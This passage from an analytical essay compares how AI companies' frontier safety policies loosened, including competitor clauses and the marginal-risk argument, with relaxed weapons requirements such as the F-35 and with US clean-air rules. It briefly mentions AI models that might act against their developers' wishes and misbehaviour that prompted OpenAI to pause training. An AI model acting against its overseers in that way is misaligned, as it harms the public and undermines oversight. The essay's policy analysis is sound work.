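| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covers misaligned models in large-scale use inside the company | Stricter |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Replaces the "medium" ceiling with "sufficiently minimize" | Unclear |
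| Anthropic, February 2026 | Turns its higher safeguards into recommendations, binding only in some competitive situations | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promises regular public risk reports that also cover some internal models | Stricter |
| OpenAI, August to September 2026 | Greatly strengthens controls on training, but halts only part of the work on a Critical model | Unclear |

All three companies loosened their clauses about competitors within about sixteen months, so this part of the drift is not unique to Anthropic. The changes that made their policies stricter mostly concern which dangers a company looks for and how much it discloses. None commits a company to stopping where it could previously have continued.

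These three cases are not independent. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they worry that others will use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs. The companies' original commitments also differed. Anthropic gave up the most because it had appeared to promise the most, while Google DeepMind had never promised very firmly to stop, so it had less to withdraw.

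### The marginal risk argument

Behind all these clauses is an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. What matters is the total risk from everyone's AI, and not the risk from one company's models.
2. A rival has, or soon will have, a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, and will go ahead whatever the company does.
3. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model will use the rival's, so the company's stronger safeguards prevent little harm.
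4. Holding back would cost the company its position at the frontier, and with it the chance to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence everyone else.
5. Lowering its safeguards therefore adds little risk and does some good.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second is difficult to check because companies keep much of their security secret. A rival may also be hurrying partly because the company is, in which case it would slow down if the company did.

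The third premise is true of some dangers and false of others. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so a second unprotected model adds little. Theft is similar, since a government that wants a powerful model can steal the one with the worst security. But a model that might act against its developers' wishes is a danger wherever somebody runs it. Suppose two companies each run a model that has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way, and that the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

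1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%

The second model adds 1.96 percentage points of risk, almost as much as it would if the first did not exist. Marginal risk is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards against misaligned models, however reckless competitors are. Anthropic's disclosure rules and OpenAI's clause do not distinguish between these cases, though OpenAI's first condition would rule out the second case if the company applied it strictly.

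Even where the third premise is true, every company can use the argument at once. Suppose three companies have models that would be equally useful to a terrorist, and the chance of an attack is 5% if at least one company has poor safeguards and zero if none does. If all three have poor safeguards, each can correctly say that improving its own would leave the risk at 5%, because the other two would still have poor ones. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though their poor safeguards together create the entire 5% risk.

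Defenders of the clauses can accept this example and still ask what one company should do. If it spends heavily on improving its safeguards and the other two do not, the risk stays at 5% and the most careful developer falls behind. The example supports an agreement between all three, or a law that binds them, but it does not show that one of them should stop alone. The 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the most advanced AI research. Williams and Freund likewise conclude that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing for regulation harder than it was in early 2026.

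This reply is a good one when the alternative is a pause of several years, but it doesn't justify everything the clauses allow. A safeguard that takes a few days or a little money does not give anyone else the lead, so a rival's failure to adopt it is no reason to drop it. OpenAI's clause covers these small safeguards as well as burdensome ones. OpenAI's experience in 2026 also suggests that a company can survive a short delay, since it interrupted some of its most important training for two weeks and still released its most capable model in early September.

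The reply also assumes that the company holding back is more careful than the ones that would overtake it, and every company can believe this about itself. In August, OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of their usual roles. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI was seeing. If Anthropic was right, OpenAI's delay gave an advantage to a developer with better safeguards, not to the less careful one the argument warns about.

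Lowering a safety requirement to match a careless competitor is still drift, even when it is the best choice available. It would stop being the best choice if companies could rely on one another to hold back. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards that would require developers to show their safeguards were adequate before passing successive limits on capability. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

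That same day, Amodei said he favours developers acting together to wait at least 60 days before they use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He promised that Anthropic, acting alone, would wait 14 days, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*.

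## Weapons procurement, where requirements first grow and are then relaxed

AI companies have been writing safety requirements in advance only since 2023, but the US military has written weapons requirements this way for decades. It decides how far an aircraft must fly, or how much armour a vehicle must carry, long before anyone has built one. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost twelve years on average to deliver a first usable version. By then the likely enemy may have changed, and most of the officers who wrote the requirements will have moved on.

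Most weapons requirements concern performance, though some protect the crew. After the requirements are first set, people tend to keep adding to what the system has to do, which is called *requirements creep*. Later, when tests show that the product will fall short, officials tend to lower some of the written minimums. Only this late lowering resembles the drift in AI companies' policies, but people who compare the two fields often confuse it with requirements creep.

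### Minimums and goals

A requirement usually starts inside one of the armed services, where staff identify something their forces cannot do and write down what a new system must achieve. A different office in the same service then manages the programme, and a contractor does most of the design and building. In procurement jargon, the people who wrote the requirement represent the "user".

The most important requirements are the *key performance parameters*. If a system cannot meet one of them, the programme may face a formal review or even cancellation. Each parameter normally has a *threshold*, which is the minimum acceptable value, and an *objective*, which is a better value worth having. (In AI policy, a capability threshold is instead the point at which a requirement begins to apply.) *Requirements Rationale Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives the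 example of an attack aircraft that must keep up a data link with a drone at a distance of at least 50 km, with an objective of 100 km, so a programme that achieves only 70 km has still succeeded.

The minimum could be a sufficient standard or an achievable one, and guides define it both ways. EMILSPEC's *Define Requirements* describes it as a sufficient standard, the value that the user judges necessary to satisfy the mission need. But AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter*, a reference page for people who manage these programmes, describes it as the minimum acceptable value "considering cost, schedule, and technology". It adds that analysts look at the maturity of the technology and the available money before anyone sets either value.

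Both definitions may describe what happens. The user begins with the mission, engineers explain what they can probably build, and the two sides agree on a number. An officer who later reads that a fighter needs a combat radius of 590 nautical miles cannot tell whether the mission would fail at 550 or 590 was just what the engineers were willing to promise. Any movement toward the achievable happened before the requirement was published, so there is no earlier published version to compare it with, as with an AI policy that was modest from the start.

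### The end of JCIDS

From 2003 to 2025 the services' requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2012) describes it as the process by which a council of senior officers identified, assessed, validated and prioritised what the forces needed. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chaired the council, and its members were the second-ranking officers of each service, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). Members judged one another's programmes, and each would soon need the others' approval, so they had some reason to be generous.

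A coauthor of *Required to Fail*, a report critical of the system, wrote in Breaking Defense (2025) that the system's worst fault was that it "divorced needs from resources". The council could declare that the forces needed something without finding the money for it. People who can approve needs without giving anything up will probably approve too many.

On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to dismantle JCIDS within 120 days. After 22 years, the individual services would again set their own requirements (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*). The council now ranks the most important operational problems facing the forces as a whole. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman, selects some of those problems and recommends money for them from a special reserve.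 The Pentagon formally put a detailed replacement in place in January 2026 (Bertuca, 2026, *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*).

The council can still call in a programme that affects several services. MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* (2026), a set of slides on the new rules, also mentions a way for the commanders who would fight a war to specify a need without a service's sponsorship if leaving it unmet would be an unacceptable risk. For urgent needs in an ongoing conflict, the slides explicitly allow compromises in training and in how well the military can sustain the equipment.

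The reform should make it harder for requirements to grow, because senior officials now have to consider needs and money together. It also makes requirements easier to relax. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version of the order dated November 7, tells the services to give procurement officials more flexibility to trade away performance for speed or lower cost. Nobody can judge the results yet, because programmes begun under the new rules are at most a year old.

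### Why requirements grow

Suppose an officer asks for an extra sensor on an aircraft already in development. If the engineers can fit it, the officer's service gets a better aircraft, but if they struggle, the programme office has to explain the delay and Congress has to find the money. In the model of how an author chooses a requirement, the officer gains from each extra point of ambition while others bear the penalty, so it makes sense for the officer to ask for nearly everything.

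Each request may also look harmless by itself. Twenty additions that each raise the cost by 2% together raise it by almost half:

1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

Some additions are justified. An enemy may field a new missile, or a war may expose a weakness nobody had considered. Raising a requirement because of new evidence about the threat is like relaxing an AI safeguard because a trial showed it to be unnecessary. Creep is a problem when the user requests something they would not have paid for from their own budget.

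In *Sources of weapon system cost growth*, Bolten (2008) tried to measure how much this matters, using the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress on 35 mature major programmes, most of them the Air Force's. RAND, which published the study, says government decisions caused more than two-thirds of the cost growth on average, far more than mistakes in the original estimates and schedules. Growth in requirements was one of the larger causes, but changes in the number of systems bought contributed more. For every 22 points of cost growth from changes in quantity, about 13 came from requirements, 10 from poor cost estimates and 9 from schedule changes.

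Requirements creep is expensive, but it is not the main reason that weapons cost more than planned. The Air Force expected to buy 132 B-2 bombers and ended up with 21, which made each aircraft much more expensive even though no one had demanded a better bomber. Cost figures like these are also weak evidence about relaxation. Officials usually save money when they lower a minimum, so a study of why costs rise will mostly detect the requirements that went up.

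Reformers have long tried to control these costs, but RAND's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* found that growth in development costs had stayed high over three decades, without significant improvement. Lorell, Payne and Mehta (2017), in *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth*, compared Air Force programmes and found that those with high cost growth were larger and more complex. This suggests that some of the causes are present when a programme begins, before any requirements are added.

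### Future Combat Systems

The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme is the best-known example of a requirement that was too ambitious from the start. In 1999 the chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, said he wanted the Army to be able to put a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. Its main tank weighed about 70 tons, and aircraft could not carry enough of them to meet that deadline. Shinseki's planners proposed a family of much lighter vehicles, together with drones, ground robots and a radio network to connect them all.

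The vehicles had to be light enough for a C-130, a medium transport aircraft that can use short, rough runways. This limited them to somewhat less than 20 tons. The Army also wanted them to protect their crews about as well as a heavy tank did. A vehicle that light could not carry enough armour for that, so the crews would rely on the network to find the enemy first and attack from a distance.

The Army set both requirements to fit the mission, which was to arrive quickly and survive on arrival. But it began full development in May 2003, when most of the critical technologies were still immature, so it did not know whether one vehicle could meet both.

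Then, during the war in Iraq, roadside bombs that a network could not detect exploded directly under vehicles and killed their crews, so the Army asked for more armour. The planned weight climbed toward 30 tons, and the Army had to give up on flying combat-ready vehicles in a C-130, which had been the reason for making them light. Meanwhile, the programme's estimated cost rose from about $90 billion to about $160 billion.

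In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles. He argued that the design still relied on better information to make up for thinner armour, which did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army soon ended the rest of the programme in its original form, having spent roughly $18 billion.

Requirements creep explains only part of this programme's failure, though people often cite it as an example. The demand for more armour came late, and for a good reason. The larger mistake was that the Army had combined the original requirements before it knew whether they were compatible. Relaxing the C-130 requirement did not save the programme, because the Army was then developing another fairly heavy vehicle at a very high price.

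### How the F-35's requirements came down

The F-35 is a stealth fighter in three versions. The Air Force flies the F-35A from ordinary runways, the Marines chose the F-35B because it can take off from a short deck and land vertically, and the Navy uses the F-35C on large aircraft carriers. Development began in 2001, and in 2012 officials loosened several requirements within a few months.

On February 14, 2012, the joint council agreed to change two of the F-35's key performance parameters. Its chairman had asked programmes to look for parameters they could modify for a substantial saving with little or no harm to the forces. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* to Congress on the F-35 gives the reasons.

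In one change, the council raised the F-35B's permitted takeoff distance from 550 feet to 600. The old limit was based on four aircraft launching from a ship together, a plan the Marines had once made for an older jet and had since abandoned. With at most two aircraft departing, more of the deck was free. Meeting the old limit would have required a more powerful engine or a much lighter aircraft.

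The search for savings prompted this change when the old limit had become expensive. The revision was still justified, because the department could explain why the forces no longer needed the shorter distance. But the planners had apparently left an outdated limit in place until the aircraft had trouble meeting it. Perhaps nobody would have reviewed it if the F-35B had managed 550 feet easily.

The other change concerned the F-35A's combat radius, the distance it can fly to a target and still return. The council kept the minimum at 590 nautical miles but changed the assumptions behind the calculation so that the aircraft would fly at the speed and altitude that testing had shown to be best for it. Under those assumptions, it exceeded the minimum. A table in the same report still lists an estimate of 584 nautical miles, which is below the minimum.

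The new assumptions may well be more accurate, since pilots would normally fly at an efficient speed and altitude. But an enemy might not always let them, and when the council chose how to measure the aircraft, it already knew that the choice could decide whether the aircraft passed. Anthropic was in a similar position when it redefined a doubling of AI progress a week before judging its own models.

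The council signed both changes on March 16. Ten days later the programme received a new official baseline, and the department could report to Congress that every key parameter met its minimum.

The better-known changes affected turning and acceleration. Neither is among the key parameters in the report to Congress, and the programme treated the changes as revisions to its performance specifications. *F-35 JSF*, the report for 2012 from the test office, DOT&E, lists the changes the programme had said it would make.

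| Version | Sustained turn, before | Sustained turn, after | Extra time to go from Mach 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A | 5.3 g | 4.6 g | 8 seconds |
| F-35B | 5.0 g | 4.5 g | 16 seconds |
| F-35C | 5.1 g | 5.0 g | at least 43 seconds |

In a 5 g turn, the pilot feels five times as heavy as usual. The turn is sustained if the aircraft can keep it up without losing speed or height. In level flight at a given speed, the rate of turn is proportional to √(n² − 1), where n is the number of g. For the F-35A, the new rate is therefore this fraction of the old one:

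√(4.6² − 1) / √(5.3² − 1) ≈ 4.49 / 5.20 ≈ 0.86

The F-35A would turn about 14% more slowly. The F-35C lost hardly any turning ability but would need at least 43 more seconds to accelerate through the speed of sound.

The report attributes these changes to "the results of air vehicle performance and flying qualities evaluations". The programme had found out what the aircraft could do and adjusted the specifications to fit. That explanation gives no reason to believe that pilots needed less than before. Tight turns may matter less to the F-35 than to older fighters, because it relies on being hard to detect and on shooting from a distance, but this was equally true when the specification was set at 5.3 g. One experienced officer told FlightGlobal that the change would have "a big tactical impact". Relaxing the specifications in this way counts as drift under the definition used for AI companies.

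The F-35 also failed a requirement that nobody lowered, which was to be less vulnerable to enemy fire than comparable older aircraft. In 2008 the programme removed several kinds of fire protection to save weight, including a shutoff valve for flammable coolant and a fire suppression system for the empty spaces around the fuel tanks. DOT&E reported that removing the protection for the coolant and for the fuel used as hydraulic fluid had made the aircraft 25% more vulnerable, and that with the fire suppression gone as well it did not meet the requirement. The programme was willing to reconsider the valve if the benefits justified the cost, but was not reconsidering protection for the hydraulic fuel.

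This became known because an office outside the programme published the findings of the programme's own vulnerability assessment. Anyone comparing successive versions of the requirements would have missed it, since the text still called for a less vulnerable aircraft.

One reason for these late adjustments is that the Pentagon was buying the aircraft before it had finished testing them. By November 2012 the programme had completed about 34% of its planned flight tests and was starting on the fifth of eleven early production batches. The following year, GAO calculated that the government would buy 289 aircraft, for $57.8 billion, before the end of development flight testing. When a test revealed a shortfall, redesigning an aircraft already in production would have cost far more than changing the specification.

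### Buying in increments

The military's remedy for requirements written too early is to write fewer of them in advance. A service buys a first version that uses technology already available, then sets the requirements for the next version once the technology for it is ready. The Pentagon made this its preferred approach in 2000.

The F-16 fighter had already shown that buying a weapon in stages could work. The Air Force introduced it around 1980 as a small, fairly simple aircraft for daytime combat. Over the next two decades it bought improved versions that could attack at night and fire longer-range missiles. Its planners did not need to predict all of these improvements in the 1970s, and the Air Force had a useful aircraft throughout.

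However, a programme under the same name may fix its final requirements at the start and only deliver them in stages. The F-35 did this, and its early stages fell well short of the contract. DOT&E found that the first twelve aircraft for the training centre came with 37 of the 51 capabilities on contract. The next stage was supposed to add 35 more, but the programme had delivered only 10 of these before the first aircraft of that batch arrived, for a total of 47 out of 86. The missing items included an instrument landing system and part of the night vision display in the pilot's helmet.

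The services accepted the aircraft, and the programme promised to add the missing capabilities later. But it needed the same engineers and test aircraft for the unfinished work and the next stage, so each delay contributed to another. The programme was also setting up a board to decide which capabilities to move to a different stage or out of the development programme. Staged delivery had made relaxation easier to overlook, because a fighter without a required instrument landing system is treated as incomplete, rather than as failing its requirement, if the system is planned for next year's version.

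The Army tried something similar with Future Combat Systems. In 2004 it decided to give its existing brigades the earliest parts to be ready, and it continued with some of them after the program's cancellation. By 2011 it had dropped most of those, after they did poorly in tests. Buying in increments limits the damage from a wrong prediction, but each increment still has to work.

Requirements creep can also undermine the approach. Officers know that a later version may never get funding, because a new administration could cancel it or a cheaper project could replace it. If they doubt a second version will come, they have good reason to demand everything in the first. To prevent this, Congress or the Pentagon would have to make a believable promise to pay for later versions, and neither can easily bind its successors.

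RAND's researchers still favour buying weapons in increments. Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015), in *Extreme Cost Growth*, studied six Air Force programmes with exceptionally large cost overruns and recommended buying in stages unless the need was so urgent that speed clearly mattered more than cost. Two years later, Lorell and colleagues advised the Air Force to "continue to experiment" with incremental strategies and to consider splitting up large programmes. This advice came seventeen years after the Pentagon had adopted the approach, so it had evidently not become routine.

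### How far the comparison with AI goes

Requirements creep is well known in weapons procurement, but it is not evidence that AI safety requirements drift downward. Military users ask for more because they benefit from the extra capability and others pay for it. A company that writes its own safety policy bears the delay, computing use or loss of customers that each safeguard causes. The incentive model predicts that such a company will ask for less, but the military record cannot confirm this because military users face different incentives.

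The early overreach is more comparable. The Army fixed a weight and a level of protection without knowing whether one vehicle could have both. AI companies and their advisers likewise called for security against the most capable states without knowing whether a company could have it and still develop AI quickly. Army planners in 2003 started from the mission, AI companies and their advisers started from the danger, and both groups assumed that the engineering would catch up. Karnofsky, for example, admitted that he expected companies to "figure something out."

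The two cases ended differently. When the Army's vehicles failed, Gates could cancel them and the Army could keep using its existing tanks. A requirement that nobody can meet is less of a threat to an organisation that can do without the product. An AI company that cancelled its most capable models would be giving up its main business, and nobody above it can make that decision for it. Impossible requirements therefore probably lead to revised policies more often at AI companies than in the military.

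The F-35 is the best support for the idea that requirements are relaxed late. By the time officials learned what the aircraft could do, most of the design was fixed and much of the money had been spent. They then changed the written standard, basing some changes on evidence about what the forces needed and others only on what the aircraft had managed in tests. Anthropic's changelog contains the same mixture.

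The services also had a reason to resist the changes, because their own pilots would have to fight in the slower aircraft, but they accepted them. Resistance inside an AI company is probably weaker, because much of the harm from a weak safeguard would fall on outsiders who have no vote on the company's policy. This argument rests mainly on the F-35, a famous and troubled programme, which is not enough to estimate how often weapons programmes relax their requirements, let alone how often AI companies will.

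It is also much easier for outsiders to see when an aircraft requirement has been relaxed. Engineers can measure a sustained turn to a tenth of a g, and the test office published both the old figure and the new one. But METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied so much that the company could have defended either answer without rewriting its standard.

Defenders of relaxation can point out that the forces still got a usable fighter. If the Pentagon had insisted on 5.3 g, it might have spent billions of dollars and several years on an improvement that pilots rarely needed. This is a good argument for most kinds of military performance, where a small shortfall makes a system only slightly less useful. It also applies to some AI safeguards. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests is worth having even if the policy called for 99%, since the remaining attackers have to work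 harder. Security for model weights is different, because a government that steals them once has a permanent copy. Security that is slightly too weak to stop that government may be little better than security that is far too weak.

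## Requirements written by someone other than the builder

A company that sets its own safety requirement bears the consequences when it falls short, so it has a reason to promise only what it expects to achieve. Legislators and regulators never have to install the safeguard themselves, so in principle they can base a requirement solely on what would make the risk low.

US air pollution law is a long test of whether requirements drift toward the achievable when someone other than the builder writes them. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress set two requirements that industry could not meet at the time, one for toxic chemicals from factories and one for new cars. Officials mostly avoided applying the factory requirement, and carmakers met most of the car requirement several years late.

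### The "ample margin of safety"

The 1970 Act required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants, defined as those that could contribute to deaths or serious illness. After listing a pollutant, the EPA had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to make them final. The limits had to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". Congress did not mention cost or feasibility, so this was almost purely a sufficient standard.

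Over the next twenty years the EPA listed eight pollutants and set limits for seven of them: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides and inorganic arsenic. It never finished limits for the eighth, coke oven emissions. In 1990 Congress wrote its own list, which named 189 pollutants.

The EPA listed so few pollutants largely because nobody there wanted to close the plants that made or used them. Many of these chemicals cause cancer, and regulators generally assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is completely harmless. An ample margin of safety, taken literally, therefore meant zero emissions, which for some chemicals would have required closing the plants. Officials could avoid ordering that by not listing the chemical. The agency owned no chemical plants, but closing them would have brought it lawsuits, angry members of Congress and blame for lost jobs. Anthropic's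 staff felt a similar pressure when a long pause could have followed if they declared that a model had crossed a threshold.

When the EPA did list a carcinogen, it tried to avoid the literal reading of the law. In 1976 it based its limits for vinyl chloride, an ingredient of PVC plastic, on the best available control technology. It proposed stricter limits the next year and withdrew them in 1985. An environmental group sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA must first decide what level of risk was acceptable, without considering cost or feasibility. The EPA could consider those factors only afterward, when choosing the extra margin of safety.

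The court added that "safe" did not have to mean free of risk, which let the EPA avoid demanding zero. In a 1989 rule on benzene, the agency said it would normally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. Until then, the EPA had based its standards partly on what was achievable, even though its mandate was purely about health, and had not said how much risk those standards left.

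### How strict rules can produce too little regulation

John Mendeloff, a scholar of regulation, offered a general explanation in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988). He wrote mainly about the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which limits workers' exposure to chemicals. OSHA adopted about 400 existing limits when it started in 1971, but by the mid-1980s it had written new standards for only about two dozen substances. Mendeloff argued that its rules were too strict and that this was why there were so few:

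1. The law pushes the agency to set each new limit as low as industry can possibly manage.
2. A very low limit is expensive, so companies fight it in hearings and in court.
3. The agency needs more evidence to win, and each rule takes years.
4. Most hazards therefore stay at their old limits, including many that a cheap, moderate rule would have reduced.

Suppose ten chemicals each kill 100 workers a year. In a decade, the agency can finish either two strict rules that each prevent 95% of one chemical's deaths or eight moderate rules that each prevent 60%.

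Strict: 2 × 95 = 190 deaths prevented a year

Moderate: 8 × 60 = 480 deaths prevented a year

The moderate rules leave 40 deaths a year from each regulated chemical, compared with 5 under the stricter rules, so an opponent could call every moderate rule inadequate. But the moderate rules save more than twice as many people in total as the stricter ones.

The argument depends on moderate rules being much quicker to write. In 1989 OSHA tried to move quickly by issuing limits for 428 substances at once, mostly by adopting existing recommendations. Unions challenged some limits as too weak, and companies challenged others as too strict. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the whole set because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit was feasible. Strictness probably does slow an agency down, but moderate rules are slow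 too if the agency has to justify each limit separately.

Mendeloff's argument is the best reason to doubt that an outside author should require whatever safeguards would be sufficient. If those safeguards are so severe that no official will admit the capability has arrived, people may get less protection than they would from a moderate requirement that officials are willing to apply.

### Limits taken from the best plants

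Congress changed the system in 1990. It listed the pollutants itself, so the EPA could no longer avoid acting by leaving one off, and it gave the agency ten years to regulate every category of large source. (A large source emits at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined.)

It also changed the basis for the EPA's limits to "maximum achievable control technology". For existing plants, a limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants in the category, or by the best five if there are fewer than thirty. A new plant must match the best similar plant already operating. The EPA may consider cost when deciding whether to go beyond this minimum, but may not use cost to weaken it.

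Suppose there are 50 plants of the same kind. The best 12%, six plants, emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 grams of a pollutant per kilogram of product. Their average, 3, becomes the limit for all 50, including plants that now emit 10. The manager of a plant emitting 10 can complain about the expense, but cannot plausibly call the limit impossible when competitors already meet it.

The EPA's standard is achievable, but the agency bases it on what the best plants have done, whereas a company writing its own policy bases the standard on what it decides it can do itself. For a badly run plant, the two standards are very different.

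Congress kept the older health-based test as a second stage. Eight years after setting a limit, the EPA must review the remaining risk. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of more than 1 in a million, the agency must consider whether protecting health with an ample margin of safety requires a tighter limit. The EPA does not have to bring the risk down to 1 in a million, because Congress preserved the approach of the benzene rule, and a court upheld the agency's reading in 2008.

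Over roughly the next fifteen years, the EPA issued 96 standards, many of them late, for 174 categories of industry. The agency estimates that emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by about three quarters between 1990 and 2017, although cleaner vehicles and state rules contributed. Even so, the second system covered far more pollution than the first.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from asking for less. Congress had also removed the EPA's discretion over listing and added firm deadlines, and either change might have helped under the old standard. The reviews of remaining risk, in which the EPA again had to decide what was sufficient, went more slowly. The agency missed many of its deadlines, and environmental groups had to get courts to set new ones.

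Outside authors can also relax their requirements later. The law lets the president exempt a plant for two years if the technology to comply isn't available and the exemption serves national security. In April 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic metals, although the EPA had found a year earlier that most coal plants already met the main new limit.

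### The 90 percent cut in car emissions

Congress wrote the limits for cars into the 1970 Act itself, requiring new cars to emit about 90% less of three pollutants within five or six years. Government scientists had roughly estimated how clean cars had to be to make the air healthy in the most polluted cities. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the bill, argued that Congress should base the limits on health even if they did not look feasible. The fine was up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rule, more than most cars cost.

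| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Took effect in 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Congress relaxed it to 1.0 for 1981; 0.4 came in from 1994 |

The carmakers said they could not meet the deadline. The law let the EPA postpone it by a year if they had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused in 1972, but a court made him reconsider. The court reasoned that a mistaken refusal could shut down a major manufacturer, which would be worse than the comparatively little harm to the air from an unnecessary delay.

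In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits, with tougher ones for California. Most American cars could meet these limits most easily with a catalytic converter, whose coating of platinum or similar metals turns leftover fuel and carbon monoxide in the exhaust into water and carbon dioxide. Most 1975 models sold in the United States had one. Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits several more times, partly because of the energy crisis, but carmakers kept the converters and improved them.

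The delays were mostly drift, because they were based on what carmakers could do, not on evidence that people could safely breathe dirtier air. The change to the nitrogen oxide limit was better justified. In 1973 the EPA admitted that its method for measuring nitrogen dioxide in the air had been faulty and that far fewer places had a problem than it had thought.

The law also made businesses other than carmakers change. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so the EPA required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from the middle of 1974. No carmaker could have arranged that alone, so a company asked in 1970 what it could achieve by itself would have had to assume leaded petrol. RAND described a similar limit on what one company can do when it judged that SL5 security would need help from the national security community.

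### California's zero-emission quotas

California tried something more ambitious in September 1990. Its Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice, this meant battery-powered cars. General Motors had shown a promising prototype that January.

The board reviewed the rule every two years and kept relaxing it:

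- In 1996 it dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002. In return, the carmakers agreed to put a limited number of demonstration cars on the road.
- In 1998 it let very clean petrol cars count for up to six of the ten percentage points in 2003.
- In 2001 it let hybrids, which have a petrol engine as well as a battery, count for part of the rest.
- In 2003, after carmakers had sued, it offered a way to comply that required only 250 fuel-cell cars from the whole industry by 2008. The original quota would have required about 100,000 zero-emission cars a year.

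A panel of battery experts had told the board in 1995 that suitable batteries would not be ready in time. This was good evidence about feasibility, but it did not show that Californians needed fewer clean cars. The change was therefore drift, even though the board did not sell cars.

The quotas eventually did some good. The board kept the programme and tightened it again once batteries improved. Companies that fell short could buy credits from those that exceeded their quotas, and Tesla earned about $68 million from such credits in early 2013, its first profitable quarter. By 2023 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrids. In 2022 the board set a target of 100% for 2035, but in June 2025 Congress and the president revoked the federal permission California needed to enforce it.

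### Why one requirement held better than the other

The catalytic converter was much closer to working in 1970 than the electric car battery was in 1990. Inventors had built converters for cars in the 1950s, and the main remaining problems were lead, durability and cost. An affordable, long-range electric car needed a battery that nobody yet knew how to make.

A converter also left the car much the same for its buyer. To meet the quotas, carmakers had to persuade Californians to buy a different product, with a shorter range and few places to charge it, because a regulator cannot create demand for a product as easily as it can require a company to build one.

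Regulators also had better information about converters than about electric cars. The firms that made catalysts wanted to sell them, so they had a reason to tell the EPA that the limits were feasible. Honda showed an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a catalyst. In the 1990s nobody had a comparable electric car to counter the carmakers' doubts.

Finally, California's quotas were easier to change than the 1970 limits. California's board could amend its quotas by its own vote at the next review. Apart from short postponements by the EPA, the 1970 limits could change only if Congress passed another law. Congress did pass such laws, but for two of the three pollutants it delayed the deadline without changing the limit. A carmaker that expects the same limit to apply in two years has good reason to keep working to meet it.

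The filters against biological weapons advice resemble the converter, because companies could add them to an existing product and most customers hardly noticed. Keeping model weights safe from a determined state is closer to the electric car of 1990, since it would change how researchers work and how customers get access. Legislators could probably have required the filters across the industry, as they did with the converter. If they had required SL5 by a fixed date, they might well have relaxed the requirement year after year, as California did, unless they were willing to stop the industry.

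### The EU's requirements for tiers not yet reached

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning very large-scale ones. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

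The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers capabilities that do not exist yet. For each main risk, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will pass the highest tier reached so far. It can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

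The forecasts could make drift easier to detect. If a company predicts that it will reach a tier in 2028, then rewrites that tier's safeguards in late 2027, the regulator can see that the change came just before the safeguards would have applied. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version of its framework within five business days, with an explanation of what changed and why. At least once a year, it must also reassess the framework and any failures to follow it.

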